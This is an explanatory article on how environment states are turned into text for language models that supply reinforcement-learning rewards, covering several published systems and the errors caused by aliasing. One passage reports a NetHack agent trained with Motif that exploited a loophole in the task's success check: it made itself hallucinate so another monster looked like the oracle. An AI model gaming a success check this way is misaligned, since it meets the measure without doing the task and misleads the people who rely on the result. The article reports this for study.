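# Describing environment states in text for language models that supply rewards

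## Why a language model that gives rewards needs the state in words

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a physics simulator or a real kitchen, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Since about 2023, researchers have tried using large language models to supply the reward. They write the goal in plain English, give the model an account of what the agent did, and convert the model's assessment into a reward. But a language model accepts text, while environments produce numbers, grids and pixels. Somebody must therefore first write or train a function that describes the environment's state in words, and any mistake or omission in that description can make the reward wrong.

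### States, actions and rewards

OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, an online introduction, defines a state, s, as a complete description of the world at one moment, and an observation, o, as a partial description that may omit something. For a robot arm in a simulator, the state might include every joint angle and velocity and the position of every object on the table. An observation might be one camera image, stored as a matrix of red, green and blue pixel values. Writers often blur the two terms. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, notes a common simplifying assumption that the observation reveals the whole state, which lets one letter stand for both.

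At each step t the agent chooses an action a_t according to its policy, π, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. The environment moves to a new state, and the reward function returns r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), which many authors shorten to R(s_t). A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, or episode. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, usually the discounted sum

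$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the basic setup the reward is the only place where the task enters. If the reward function favours the wrong thing, a good learning algorithm will find the wrong thing efficiently.

Writing a good reward function by hand is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and it is not clear how to express "scrambled" in sensor readings. A simple approximation will often reward behaviour that leaves the egg raw. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar difficulty with folding cloth, where the function would have to track many separate points on the fabric, and the relevant points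 can change from one fold to the next.

A reward that arrives only on success gives the agent very little to learn from, so designers add intermediate rewards. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) warns that these can bias the agent towards a poor policy. Getting them right usually takes a lot of manual trial and error.

Many of these same tasks are easy to state in a sentence. *GoalLadder* (2025) uses "open the drawer" and "close the window" as examples, and a person who hears either one knows roughly what counts as progress. This contrast is the main reason to use a language model.

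### What a language model takes in

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how the model then encodes each token as a long vector of numbers and estimates a probability for every possible next token. The model generates text by picking a token and repeating the step. Because developers train these models on hundreds of billions of words, a model can often determine whether a described outcome meets a described goal without further training on that task. It can therefore serve as a reward provider, a pretrained model whose judgements are used as the reward or to train a reward model.

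A vision-language model (VLM) takes images as well as text. Some VLMs, such as CLIP, convert an image and a sentence into vectors in the same space and return a single number for how well they match. Others, such as GPT-4V, accept images in the prompt and answer in text. Many current models can work from text alone or from text and images, so the useful distinction is whether the reward system gives the model a sentence or an image.

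### From state to reward

With a sentence, the chain runs as follows, in the form that Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) set out in *Reward Design with Language Models*:

1. The environment is in state s.
2. A state-to-text function, d, turns s into a description, d(s). Papers also call this function a parser or a captioner.
3. A prompt puts d(s) together with the goal, l, and a question, such as whether the agent has reached the goal.
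4. The language model answers in text.
5. A second small function, g, turns the answer into a number, for instance 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

In one line:

$$r(s) = g\big(\mathrm{LLM}(l, d(s))\big).$$

The function d can also take a transition from one state to the next, or a whole trajectory. It is often simple. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) describes one, the "Textualizer", that rewrites recorded play in symbolic games as language for a model to learn from. For Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, it puts the grid of symbols into a fixed template with the turn number and the instructions. The same kind of template can also work for a model that gives rewards.

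In the formula, the state s appears only in the description d. The goal, the question and the model stay the same throughout training. Apart from random variation in the model's answers, two states can therefore receive different rewards only if d describes them differently.

A system that uses a VLM replaces d with a rendering function, ψ, which maps the state to an image. ψ may be a simulator's graphics engine or a real camera. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as VLM(l, ψ(s)), with an optional context added. Using ψ saves the work of describing the state in words, but like d, it can lose information before the reward is computed. For example, a still image of a moving arm does not contain the arm's velocity.

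Language models supply rewards in three main ways. A model can judge the description of an episode against the goal, as in the chain above. It can also compare two descriptions and label the better one, and a separate reward model then learns from many of these preference labels. Finally, it can write reward code, a program that computes the reward from state variables. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) reviews Text2Reward and Eureka, which work this way. Reward code does not require a sentence for each state, but someone must still have given the variables names that the model can understand.

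### One state, two sentences

An invented example shows how much can hang on d. A robot arm has the goal "put the cup on the shelf". Leaving out the joint angles, the simulator reports the state as seven numbers:

s = (0.62, 0.10, 0.99, 0.62, 0.10, 0.99, 0.07)

The first three numbers give the position of the cup's centre in metres, the next three the position of the gripper's centre, and the last the gap between the gripper's fingers. The cup is 10 centimetres tall and 7 wide, and the top of the shelf is 0.90 metres above the floor. A reader can calculate from these figures that the fingers are closed around the cup and that the cup's base is 4 centimetres above the shelf.

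A robot is holding a cup just above a shelf, and two programmers have each written a rule that describes the state in words. The first rule checks whether the cup's centre is over the shelf and within 10 centimetres of its surface. Some tolerance is necessary because the centre of a cup resting on the shelf is 5 centimetres up. This rule prints "The cup is on the shelf." The second rule also compares the gripper's position and finger gap with the cup's, and it prints "The gripper is holding the cup just above the shelf." A competent language model asked whether the robot has put the cup on the shelf will answer yes to the first sentence and no to the second. Both answers are correct given the descriptions, but they produce rewards of 1 and 0 for the same state. An agent that trains on the first rule can earn full reward by holding the cup above the shelf, so the reward gives it no incentive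 to let go.

Pasting the seven numbers into the prompt is possible, since digits are text, and is a very plain choice of d, but somebody would still have to explain in words what each number refers to, how big the cup is and how high the shelf is. The model would also have to do the arithmetic for every state. Images make the problem much worse, since one colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels is 921,600 numbers. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) lists the conversion of rich numeric signals into tokens as an open problem for the whole area, because it loses detail that precise control requires.

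*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) reports that structured text descriptions of the world, with no other input, can support accurate reward predictions that carry over to new cases. In the cup example, the seven numbers were enough to settle the question, and so was the second sentence. The failure came from a tolerance that one programmer chose. Deformable objects, such as a rope or a cloth, look harder. Wang and colleagues argue that their exact state is difficult to describe accurately in language, and that methods that compare descriptions also rely on ground-truth state information, which may not be easy to get outside a simulator.

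### Two meanings of grounding

Researchers call this link between words and the world "grounding", a term with two meanings. The older one comes from cognitive science. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything in themselves, when the computer manipulates them only by their shape and people supply the interpretation. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every entry leads to more signs the learner cannot read. Harnad proposed tying the most basic symbols to sensory experience, for example through learned detectors for the features that distinguish a horse from other animals. The problem also applies to systems that work on text, because words are symbols too, as *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points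 out.

Engineers usually use "grounding" in a narrower sense. In *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024) define it as linking language with an agent's observations and actions, and cite Harnad for the definition. In *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) found that researchers in language processing use the term for any link between text and data or a non-text medium.

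The answer to either of the two questions can be yes when the answer to the other is no. The second programmer's rule connects the word "cup" to the right sensor readings, but it is a few lines of arithmetic with no understanding of what a cup is. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models trained only on text have internal states that refer to things in the world, and that adding images is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Even if they are right, a model whose word "cup" refers to cups will still give the wrong reward if it receives a false sentence about a particular cup. The engineering sense is therefore the one that matters for reward design, and anyone with access to the simulator can check it. Grounding in this sense is still an unsolved problem. *Reward-Zero* (2026) lists brittle grounding, where the environment's observations do not match the textual abstractions,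 among the remaining challenges for rewards based on language.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning turns judgements about which of two trajectories is better into numerical rewards that an agent can maximise. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. They trained a neural network, r̂, to predict rewards that would explain the answers, and trained the agent on those predictions. The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment.

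The link between answers and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, each item i has a hidden strength p_i > 0, and a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p_i = e^{r_i}, allows the scores to take any value. For two trajectory segments σ¹ and σ², the score is the sum of predicted rewards along the segment:

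$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. Equal sums give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

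Training adjusts r̂ to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, by minimising the loss

$$-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1],$$

in which the minus sign applies to both terms. Here μ records the answer: all its weight goes on the preferred segment, or half on each if the judge calls them equally good.

A pretrained model can serve as the judge. Wang and colleagues use a VLM to compare two images, whereas a language model compares two descriptions, d(σ¹) and d(σ²). The network r̂ may still take the full observation as input, but the cup example suggests that this does not recover what the descriptions missed. Under the first programmer's rule, a hovering cup and a cup at rest are both described as "The cup is on the shelf", so the judge has no basis for choosing between them. If the system records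 a tie, the loss for that pair is smallest when r̂ gives the two situations equal reward. If it discards the pair, as Wang and colleagues do when their VLM detects no difference, r̂ learns nothing from that pair about letting go of the cup.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a human judge answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. This assumption suits errors that vary from one answer to the next, but a faulty rule in d produces the same wrong sentence every time the state comes up, so collecting more labels only reinforces the resulting error in r̂.

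## How state-to-text functions are built

Most published state-to-text functions are short programs, like the two rules in the cup example. They take less work to write when the environment already contains more text. For example, the moves in a negotiation game are almost sentences, whereas a robot simulator outputs only a list of numbers, so someone has to decide which of them to mention and what to call them.

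### Parsers for tasks that are close to text

Kwon and colleagues join four strings to make each prompt. The first describes the task. The second describes what the user wants, through a few worked examples or a short phrase. The third is an account of what happened in the episode, produced by a function d. The fourth is a question about whether the agent's behaviour meets the user's objective. A second function, g, searches GPT-3's answer for "Yes" or "No". If it finds neither word, training skips the episode. The researchers wrote d and g by hand, separately for each task.

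In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the Responder, accepts or rejects. Rejection leaves both with nothing. The agent plays the Responder, and a user may want it to turn down any offer below, say, 30%. The function d needs to print only the proposed split and the Responder's choice, which fully describe a round. Kwon and colleagues measured labelling accuracy, the share of rewards during training that agreed with a reward function they had written to stand in for the user. The language model averaged 0.91, against 0.67 for a small neural network trained on the same examples. A single example was enough if it came with a short explanation, but accuracy dropped by about 32% without one.

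In DealOrNoDeal, two players, Alice and Bob, divide some books, hats and balls over up to 100 turns, and the user wants Alice to negotiate in a particular style. A "stubborn" Alice, for example, keeps repeating the same proposal. The players choose from five kinds of move, such as "propose: books=1, hats=2, balls=1", so the state-to-text function d can print the moves in order with hardly any translation. The language model's labelling accuracy averaged 0.90, against 0.50 for the small network. Kwon and colleagues' sample negotiations end with both players' points, which makes some styles very easy to judge. They define "competitive", for instance, as Alice getting more points than Bob.

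The third task, a set of matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, does not use d in the same way, because its prompt contains no account of an episode. The prompt lists a game's four possible outcomes, with the payoffs to both players, and asks which of them satisfy a goal such as the greatest total welfare. The researchers read the answers and converted them to rewards by hand. Accuracy was only 0.61, although the prompt described each game completely. One wrong outcome in an answer reduced its score to zero, but GPT-3 also made mistakes in reasoning about the outcomes, so a complete description does not guarantee a correct reward. For most goals, GPT-3 did worse when the researchers shuffled which payoffs belonged to which actions.

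The trained agents did well on all three tasks. In DealOrNoDeal, they behaved as the user wanted 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained on the true reward. In a pilot study, ten people chose a style and rated the resulting agents from 1 to 5. Agents trained on the chosen style averaged 3.72, and those trained on its opposite averaged 1.56. These results support using a language model to supply rewards, but they are weak evidence about state-to-text functions because these games left very little room for error in converting states to text.

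### Templates filled from a simulator

A world with objects in it needs a fuller description. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) presents ELLM, which rewards an agent for reaching goals that a language model suggests. Its first test environment is Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters.

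ELLM uses two state-to-text functions. The state captioner describes what is around the agent, by filling in a template:

1. The simulator supplies the type of object in each visible grid cell, and the captioner lists each type once, without counting.
2. It names the object that the agent is facing.
3. It lists the items in the agent's inventory.
4. It adds a word for any health measure below its maximum, such as "hungry" when the food level is under 9.

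One caption in this format begins "You see water, grass, cow, and diamond. You are targeting grass." It then mentions a plant in the inventory. The language model takes the caption and a list of permitted verbs as input and suggests goals. Reasonable goals here include drinking the water, chopping the grass and attacking the cow.

The transition captioner describes what the agent has just done. It is a lookup table from actions to short phrases such as "eat cow". A smaller language model, SentenceBERT, converts this phrase and each suggested goal into vectors, and the reward depends on how closely they match:

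$$r = \begin{cases} \Delta^{\max} & \text{if } \Delta^{\max} > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \Delta^{\max} = \max_{i=1,\dots,k} \frac{E(c)\cdot E(g_i)}{\lVert E(c)\rVert \, \lVert E(g_i)\rVert}$$

Here c is the transition caption, g_1 to g_k are the suggested goals, and E is the function that turns text into a vector. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. T is a threshold that the designer sets. If the model suggested "chop grass" and the agent chops grass, the caption matches the goal word for word and the reward is 1. If the caption's similarity to the closest goal is below T, the reward is 0. ELLM also removes goals that the agent has already reached in the episode, so the agent cannot earn the same reward repeatedly.

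In ELLM, the large model only proposes goals. The transition captioner and the comparison of vectors determine whether the agent has reached one, so the rewards depend heavily on the captioner's lookup table. The table also needs a test of whether an action succeeded. Du and colleagues checked only that the agent had attempted the action in front of the right kind of object, so the agent occasionally earned a reward for trying to mine stone without a pickaxe.

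Their second environment, Housekeep, simulates a robot that tidies a house. A sensor built into the simulator reports which objects and receptacles are in view, what the robot is holding and where each object is. The language model then answers a yes-or-no question about each object-receptacle pair, such as whether a vase belongs in the kitchen sink. The robot acts through small movements, such as turning or looking down, but these needed no descriptions because the captions mention only objects and places.

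In Crafter, ELLM agents unlocked about 6 of the game's achievements per episode. Agents with a hand-built reward for sensible goals unlocked about 9, and agents that only looked for novelty unlocked fewer than 3. In Housekeep, ELLM agents put more objects in the right place than the comparison methods in three of four scenes. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly assume a captioner already exists. In a simulator, a captioner can use the internal state directly, whereas a physical robot would need an object detector or a trained captioning model.

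Templates can also summarise a whole episode. *Beyond Human Preferences* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule-based "Language Interpreter" in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent must pick up a key and open a door. A sample description says that the agent succeeded, that "it took 500 steps totally", and that it dropped the key 67 times. The language model compares two such descriptions, and its preferences serve as labels for training a reward model whose only inputs are success, the number of steps and the number of times the agent dropped the key.

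Agents that trained on this reward settled on a good policy after about 50,000 steps, less than half the number needed with the game's original reward. They could also follow an extra instruction, to drop the key exactly three times, after the researchers added one sentence to the prompt. However, the language model only had to weigh a few facts against each other, because a program had already determined whether the agent had succeeded and picked out the events that mattered for the template. The game's original reward used two of the same facts, success and the number of steps. The faster learning must therefore have come from how the new reward weighed them or from the third fact, the dropped keys.

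*C$^2$T* (2026) uses a fixed captioner for traffic lights in a city simulator. The captioner reports each light's phase and how long it has lasted, along with queues, delays and other measurements. A language model then compares pairs of captions, and its preferences are used to train a reward for the controllers. The sampling procedure favours pairs that differ in congestion or safety, so the designers' view of what matters affects both how the captions are worded and which pairs the model compares.

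### Text that the environment already prints

Some environments come with text that their developers wrote for human players. NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player explores, collects items and fights monsters, prints a short message on about 10 to 20% of its screens. Typical examples are "The door opens." and "You hit the newt." *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) uses these messages as captions, so it did not need a new state-to-text function.

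Motif works in three stages. The researchers first collected screens from many games that an existing agent had played at different stages of its training. They showed pairs of messages to Llama 2, an open-weight language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked which was the better sign of progress, with the option of choosing neither. The answers then trained a reward model, r_φ, by the comparison method that Christiano and colleagues used. Finally, a new agent trained on an adjusted version of that reward:

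$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r_\phi(m) / N(m)^{\beta} & \text{if } r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In this formula, m is the message and N(m) counts how often it has appeared in the episode. The threshold ε removes small rewards, which are more likely to be noise. The exponent β controls how quickly the reward for a repeated message shrinks. If β were 1, a message would earn a third of its original reward once N reached 3.

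The reward model takes only the message as input, so r_φ gives every screen without a message the same value, whatever is happening in the dungeon. Even so, agents trained on Motif's reward alone scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score itself, and combining the two rewards worked better still. Motif agents also made progress on tasks that required reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, while the comparison methods never succeeded at these tasks.

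The captions also contained enough information to distinguish between goals. When Klissarov and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking for agents that collect gold, the resulting agent collected 106% more gold than one trained with a neutral prompt. Similar sentences about combat and descending the dungeon led to 150% more kills but only 17% more descents.

In NetHack's "oracle" task, the agent has to find a character called the oracle, who lives deep in the dungeon. An agent trained with Motif combined with the task's own reward succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a monster called a yellow mold and eat the corpse, which makes the player hallucinate. Hallucination changes how other monsters appear on the screen, and the agent waited until one of them looked like the oracle. The task's success check relied on this appearance,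 so it counted this as success.

The 30% figure therefore doesn't show that Motif can find the oracle. Klissarov and colleagues also tested a version of the task in which success during hallucination doesn't count, and they report that Motif still performed well, though with a lower success rate. With a reworded prompt, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle even in the original version.

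The score results are strong evidence that a reward can work with coarse captions of events. It probably helped that the agent's policy also received the game screen and the player's statistics, and that NetHack's developers had already decided which events deserved a message to the player. This approach saves work only in environments that already have such messages, and few robot simulators do.

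### Numbers written out as text

Another option is to put the state's raw numbers in the prompt. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this for a simulated robot arm in a set of tasks called MetaWorld. In its method, RL-SaLLM-F, a language model compares two ten-step trajectories. In a button-pressing task, each trajectory is three lists of coordinates, labeled "tcp" (the tip of the arm), "obj" (the object to touch) and "target" (where the object should end up). One list begins with the position [-0.0567, 0.8098, 0.4486].

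Human choices still shape this text. Tu and colleagues cut the state from 39 numbers to 17 for most tasks, leaving out object rotations that they judged irrelevant. They also wrote the sentences that explain the labels. Raw numbers need such explanations, but the explanations can be wrong. One of theirs gives the coordinate range as 0 to 1, although the first coordinate in the sample is negative. A capable model can probably ignore this error.

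The model did not read the numbers very well. Tu and colleagues compared its answers with labels computed from the simulator's own reward. On the button task, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, agreed with those labels 58.2% of the time, when random guessing would score about 50%. Two changes helped:

- The researchers asked each question twice, with the trajectories in the opposite order the second time, and discarded the pair if the answers conflicted. Accuracy rose to 64.8%.
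- They asked the model to write an improved trajectory in the same format. The program converted this back into numbers and added it to the training data as the better of a pair. Accuracy on the sampled pairs then rose to 72.3%, because the agent improved and produced trajectories that were easier to tell apart.

The second change depends on a program being able to turn the text back into a state. Numeric text allows this, but a sentence such as "The cup is on the shelf" does not, because it fits many states.

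Even with labels this inaccurate, agents succeeded 57% to 90% of the time on six of the tasks. On several tasks they matched agents whose labels came from the simulator's reward. The low accuracy also has causes other than the format. Early in training, both trajectories usually fail, and it is hard for anyone to say which failure is better. The larger GPT-4o gave more accurate labels on the one task where the researchers tried it.

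*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes trajectories as lists of grid positions and asks a language model which of two is better, given the goal position. The lists contain everything needed to answer, but several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did poorly, mainly because they miscounted how often the goal position appeared. GPT-4.1, which could write and run a short Python program, labelled all 100 test pairs correctly. This counting problem should shrink as models improve, and a model that can run code largely avoids it.

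In *PrefCLM*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give the language model a short description of the task and a summary of the environment, but no trajectories. The summary is written as Python classes that name the available states and actions. The model uses this information to write a function that scores a whole trajectory. The researchers typically collect ten such functions from separate runs of GPT-4o and use them to compare pairs of trajectories. People therefore describe the variables in text only once, and the functions process the numbers from then on.

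The ten functions often disagree, and PrefCLM combines their scores using Dempster-Shafer theory, which allows for indecision. Suppose one function gives two trajectories scores of 6 and 4, or 60% and 40% of the total. PrefCLM assigns indecision a share equal to 0.3 times one minus the gap between these percentages, or 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. It divides the rest in proportion, giving 46% to the first trajectory and 30% to the second. For a function with scores of 9 and 1, the gap is wider, and the shares are 85% for the first trajectory, 9% for the second and 6% for indecision. Combining the two functions gives about 88%, 10% and 2%, so the function with the wider gap counts for more.

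Agents trained on these preferences did about as well on most tasks as agents trained on labels from expert-written rewards, and did better on two robot-arm tasks. Using ten functions instead of one improved the results, but increasing the number to twenty made almost no difference.

### How much of the work a language model can take over

The table sets out what each of these systems needs from people and from the environment.

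| System | Text that the language model reads | Who writes it | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | Moves and outcome of a game | Researchers, with one parser per game | Record of the game |
| ELLM (Du and colleagues) | Objects in view, inventory, health | Researchers, as a template | Simulator's object labels |
| Shen and colleagues | Success, step count, key events | Researchers, as a template | Log of events, including success |
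| Motif (Klissarov and colleagues) | Game messages | NetHack's developers | Messages on the screen |
| RL-SaLLM-F (Tu and colleagues) | Labelled coordinates | Researchers choose and explain the variables | Exact positions |
| PrefCLM | Summary of the environment as Python classes | Researchers | Names of states and actions; their values, to run the code |

People wrote or selected the text in every case. Shared software reduces the effort only a little. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides a "LanguageWrapper" that adds text to any environment built on Gymnasium, a standard programming interface. The wrapper handles the routine steps, but a programmer still has to write the function that converts an observation into a description for each environment.

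Several recent systems use a language model for parts of this job, though mostly for purposes other than judging descriptions. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) automates the naming of variables. One model uses a written description of the system to identify the quantity at each position in the state vector, and another uses the result to write reward code. Somebody must still supply an accurate description of the system. In *LERO* (2025), a language model writes a function that adds information to what each agent in a team observes, then revises it based on training results. The function's output goes to the agents' policies, so it need not be readable.

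*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to automating d. It uses language models to propose and revise programs that condense a language-model agent's interaction history into a short summary, so the agent doesn't have to carry the full history from step to step. A search procedure looks for programs whose summaries let a fixed agent perform as well as it did with the full history. The finished program is deterministic, like a hand-written template, but no person has to choose what goes into the summary.

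A trained network can also produce the text. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) trains a language model with 135 million parameters to label an agent's behaviour. A small added network converts each state and action into a single vector, which the language model receives as though it were a word. Training adjusts the added network first, then both networks together. This method needs no template, but the captioner learns by imitating existing labels, so its quality depends on their source. Du and colleagues likewise trained a version of their transition captioner on a mixture of human and synthetic descriptions.

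Automating the design of d is harder for a reward provider than for an agent. *LERO* and *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* can both test a candidate function by checking how well an agent performs with it, but designers usually turn to a language model for rewards because they lack a reliable measure of performance. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, identifies the related problem of whether a description in words keeps enough information for the policy to work well. A reward provider needs the description to keep every difference that affects whether the agent has met the goal, and an agent's performance on some other task does not test this.

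A few human judgements could help screen state-to-text functions written by a language model. In one version of PrefCLM, an expert compares 15 pairs of trajectories, and the system keeps only the scoring functions that mostly agree with the expert. The same filter could work for state-to-text functions, as long as the expert's pairs included situations that a poor description would confuse, such as a cup held just above a shelf and a cup resting on it.

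## What a description leaves out

Every state-to-text function leaves something out, and an omission can make the reward wrong even if the description is true. The cause is aliasing, in which two different states get the same description, so the reward provider cannot tell them apart. A short calculation gives the minimum resulting error.

### The smallest possible error

Suppose that states s₁ and s₂ have the same description, so d(s₁) = d(s₂), but deserve different rewards. Write R(s) for the reward that the designer would give with full knowledge of the state, and Δ for the gap |R(s₁) − R(s₂)|. The reward provider reads the same prompt in both cases, so both states receive the same reward, c. The gap can be no larger than the two errors added together:

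$$\Delta = |R(s_1) - R(s_2)| \le |R(s_1) - c| + |c - R(s_2)|.$$

So at least one error is Δ/2 or more. The best c is the midpoint between the two deserved rewards, which makes both errors exactly Δ/2.

This argument does not depend on the model, so GPT-3, the best model of 2026 and a human expert would all face the same limit if they read the same sentence. If a model's answers vary at random, the limit applies to its average reward, because the probability of each answer is the same whenever the prompt is the same.

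For example, the captioner that Du and colleagues wrote for ELLM in the game Crafter lists each kind of item in the player's inventory once, so the caption mentions "wood" in the same way whether the player has one piece or five. Suppose a designer used these captions to reward an agent for gathering wood, at 0.2 per piece for up to five pieces. ELLM did not do this. The table shows the errors for three values of c.

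| Pieces of wood | Deserved reward | Error if c = 0.2 | Error if c = 0.6 | Error if c = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The gap between one piece and five is 0.8, so the largest error is at least 0.4 for any c. With any c, the agent also gains nothing by chopping a second tree.

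A low average error can hide this problem. If the agent has one piece of wood in 90% of the tested states and five in the other 10%, a reward of 0.2 for every state is wrong by only 0.08 on average. But it is 0.8 too low in the states with five pieces, which are the ones the designer wanted the agent to reach.

A longer record sometimes removes the aliasing between states that share a description. ELLM's transition captioner outputs a phrase such as "chop tree" for each action, and a model that read all the phrases from an episode could count them. Aliasing would then remain only between episodes whose full text is the same.

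The limit also does not fully apply when a separate network learns from preference labels and takes the full state as input. This network can give different rewards to states with the same description, but the difference comes from what it learned from other pairs, so the worse state may get the higher reward.

Aliasing does no harm when Δ is zero, as when a description of a chess position leaves out the colour of the table. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* summarises a 2006 classification by Lihong Li and colleagues of the ways an agent can safely merge states. The strictest category preserves immediate rewards and the transitions between states, while looser ones preserve only the value of each action, or only the action that a policy selects. The loosest standard is not enough for a reward provider. An agent should keep chopping whether it has one piece of wood or four,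 so a description that merges those two states is enough for choosing its next action, but not for rewarding it for each piece.

### Omissions in a working captioner

ELLM's captions also omit quantities outside the inventory. They don't count the objects in view, so one tree and a forest both appear as "tree". The word "hungry" covers both a player who is slightly hungry and one who is close to starving. If a designer wanted a reward equal to the food level divided by its maximum of 9, levels 8 and 1 should get about 0.89 and 0.11. A reward based only on the word "hungry" would be the same for both levels, so it would be wrong by at least about 0.39 for one of them.

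The simulator had all of this information, but leaving it out was reasonable for ELLM's purpose. A model that suggests goals such as "chop tree" needs to know that there is a tree, but the exact number of trees hardly matters.

Spatial arrangement caused a clearer problem. After pretraining, Du and colleagues tested their agents on seven tasks, one of which was to plant two plants in a row. They point out that even a highly skilled ELLM agent could not have learned this task in advance, because the state captioner cannot describe a "row". Its caption contains "plant" whether the two plants are side by side or at opposite edges of the view, and the transition captioner prints "place plant" in both cases. A reward based on either caption would therefore be the same for both arrangements.

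In these tests, the omission deprived ELLM of a head start but did not make the task impossible. The new agents trained on each task's own reward, which did not depend on the captions, and the pretrained agent supplied only half of their exploratory actions. ELLM was the only method in the main comparison with some success on all seven tasks. A system rewarded only through the captions would not have had a separate task reward to learn from.

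The simulator has the plants' positions, so a few lines of code could add the missing facts, for instance by printing "two plants, side by side".

### Cloth, rope and water

Some states are much harder to put into words than others. A rigid mug has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation, and phrases such as "upside down on the shelf" cover most of the arrangements people care about. By contrast, the cloth in one of Wang and colleagues' simulated tasks is a mesh of 40 by 40 particles, which takes 4,800 coordinates to specify. Everyday English has only a handful of words, such as "folded" and "crumpled", for all the shapes the cloth can form. Rope is similarly hard to describe, and so is liquid, which can also split into separate drops.

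Fine contact is hard to describe because ordinary vocabulary is too coarse. A few numbers are enough to give the offset and tilt of a peg going into a tight hole, but "the peg is lined up with the hole" can be true of a peg that will slide in and of one that will jam. Du and colleagues give fine-grained manipulation as an example of a task where language may be unable to express the relevant common sense.

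Wang and colleagues argue for judging images partly because the exact state of an object such as cloth is hard to put into words, and because the points on the cloth that reward code would have to track can change from one fold to another.

An obvious reply is to give the language model a list of coordinates for these points. Wang and colleagues' own experiments suggest that such a list would contain enough information, at least in a simulator, because the policies they trained acted on numbers and not on images:

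- For folding cloth, the policy received the positions of 64 points, an 8 by 8 sample of the mesh, and the position of the picker that holds the cloth.
- For straightening a rope, it received 36 numbers.
- For moving a glass of water to a target without spilling, it received seven. These included the height of the water and the amounts inside and outside the glass.

The water task is a weak example for their argument because a sentence could give the distance to the target and the share of the water that has spilled, the two facts the goal mentions. On the cloth task, agents did better with labels computed from the benchmark's own reward function than with labels from the VLM. The simulator's numbers evidently contained the information needed to judge the fold, although a program, not a language model, read them.

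Cloth coordinates are easier to use after some geometry. The goal in this task is a diagonal fold that brings the top left corner to the bottom right. With the rows and columns of the 8 by 8 sample numbered from 0 to 7, a perfect fold places the point in row i and column j on top of the point in row 7 − j and column 7 − i. The 8 points along the crease stay in place, and the other 56 form 28 pairs. A short program can measure the distance between the points in each pair and print "The average distance between matching points is 2 centimetres."

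This sentence is much more informative than "The top left corner is on the bottom right corner", which is also true of a crumpled cloth with those two corners pinned together. It still misses some detail, because each sampled point stands for 25 particles and a small wrinkle between the points would not affect the number.

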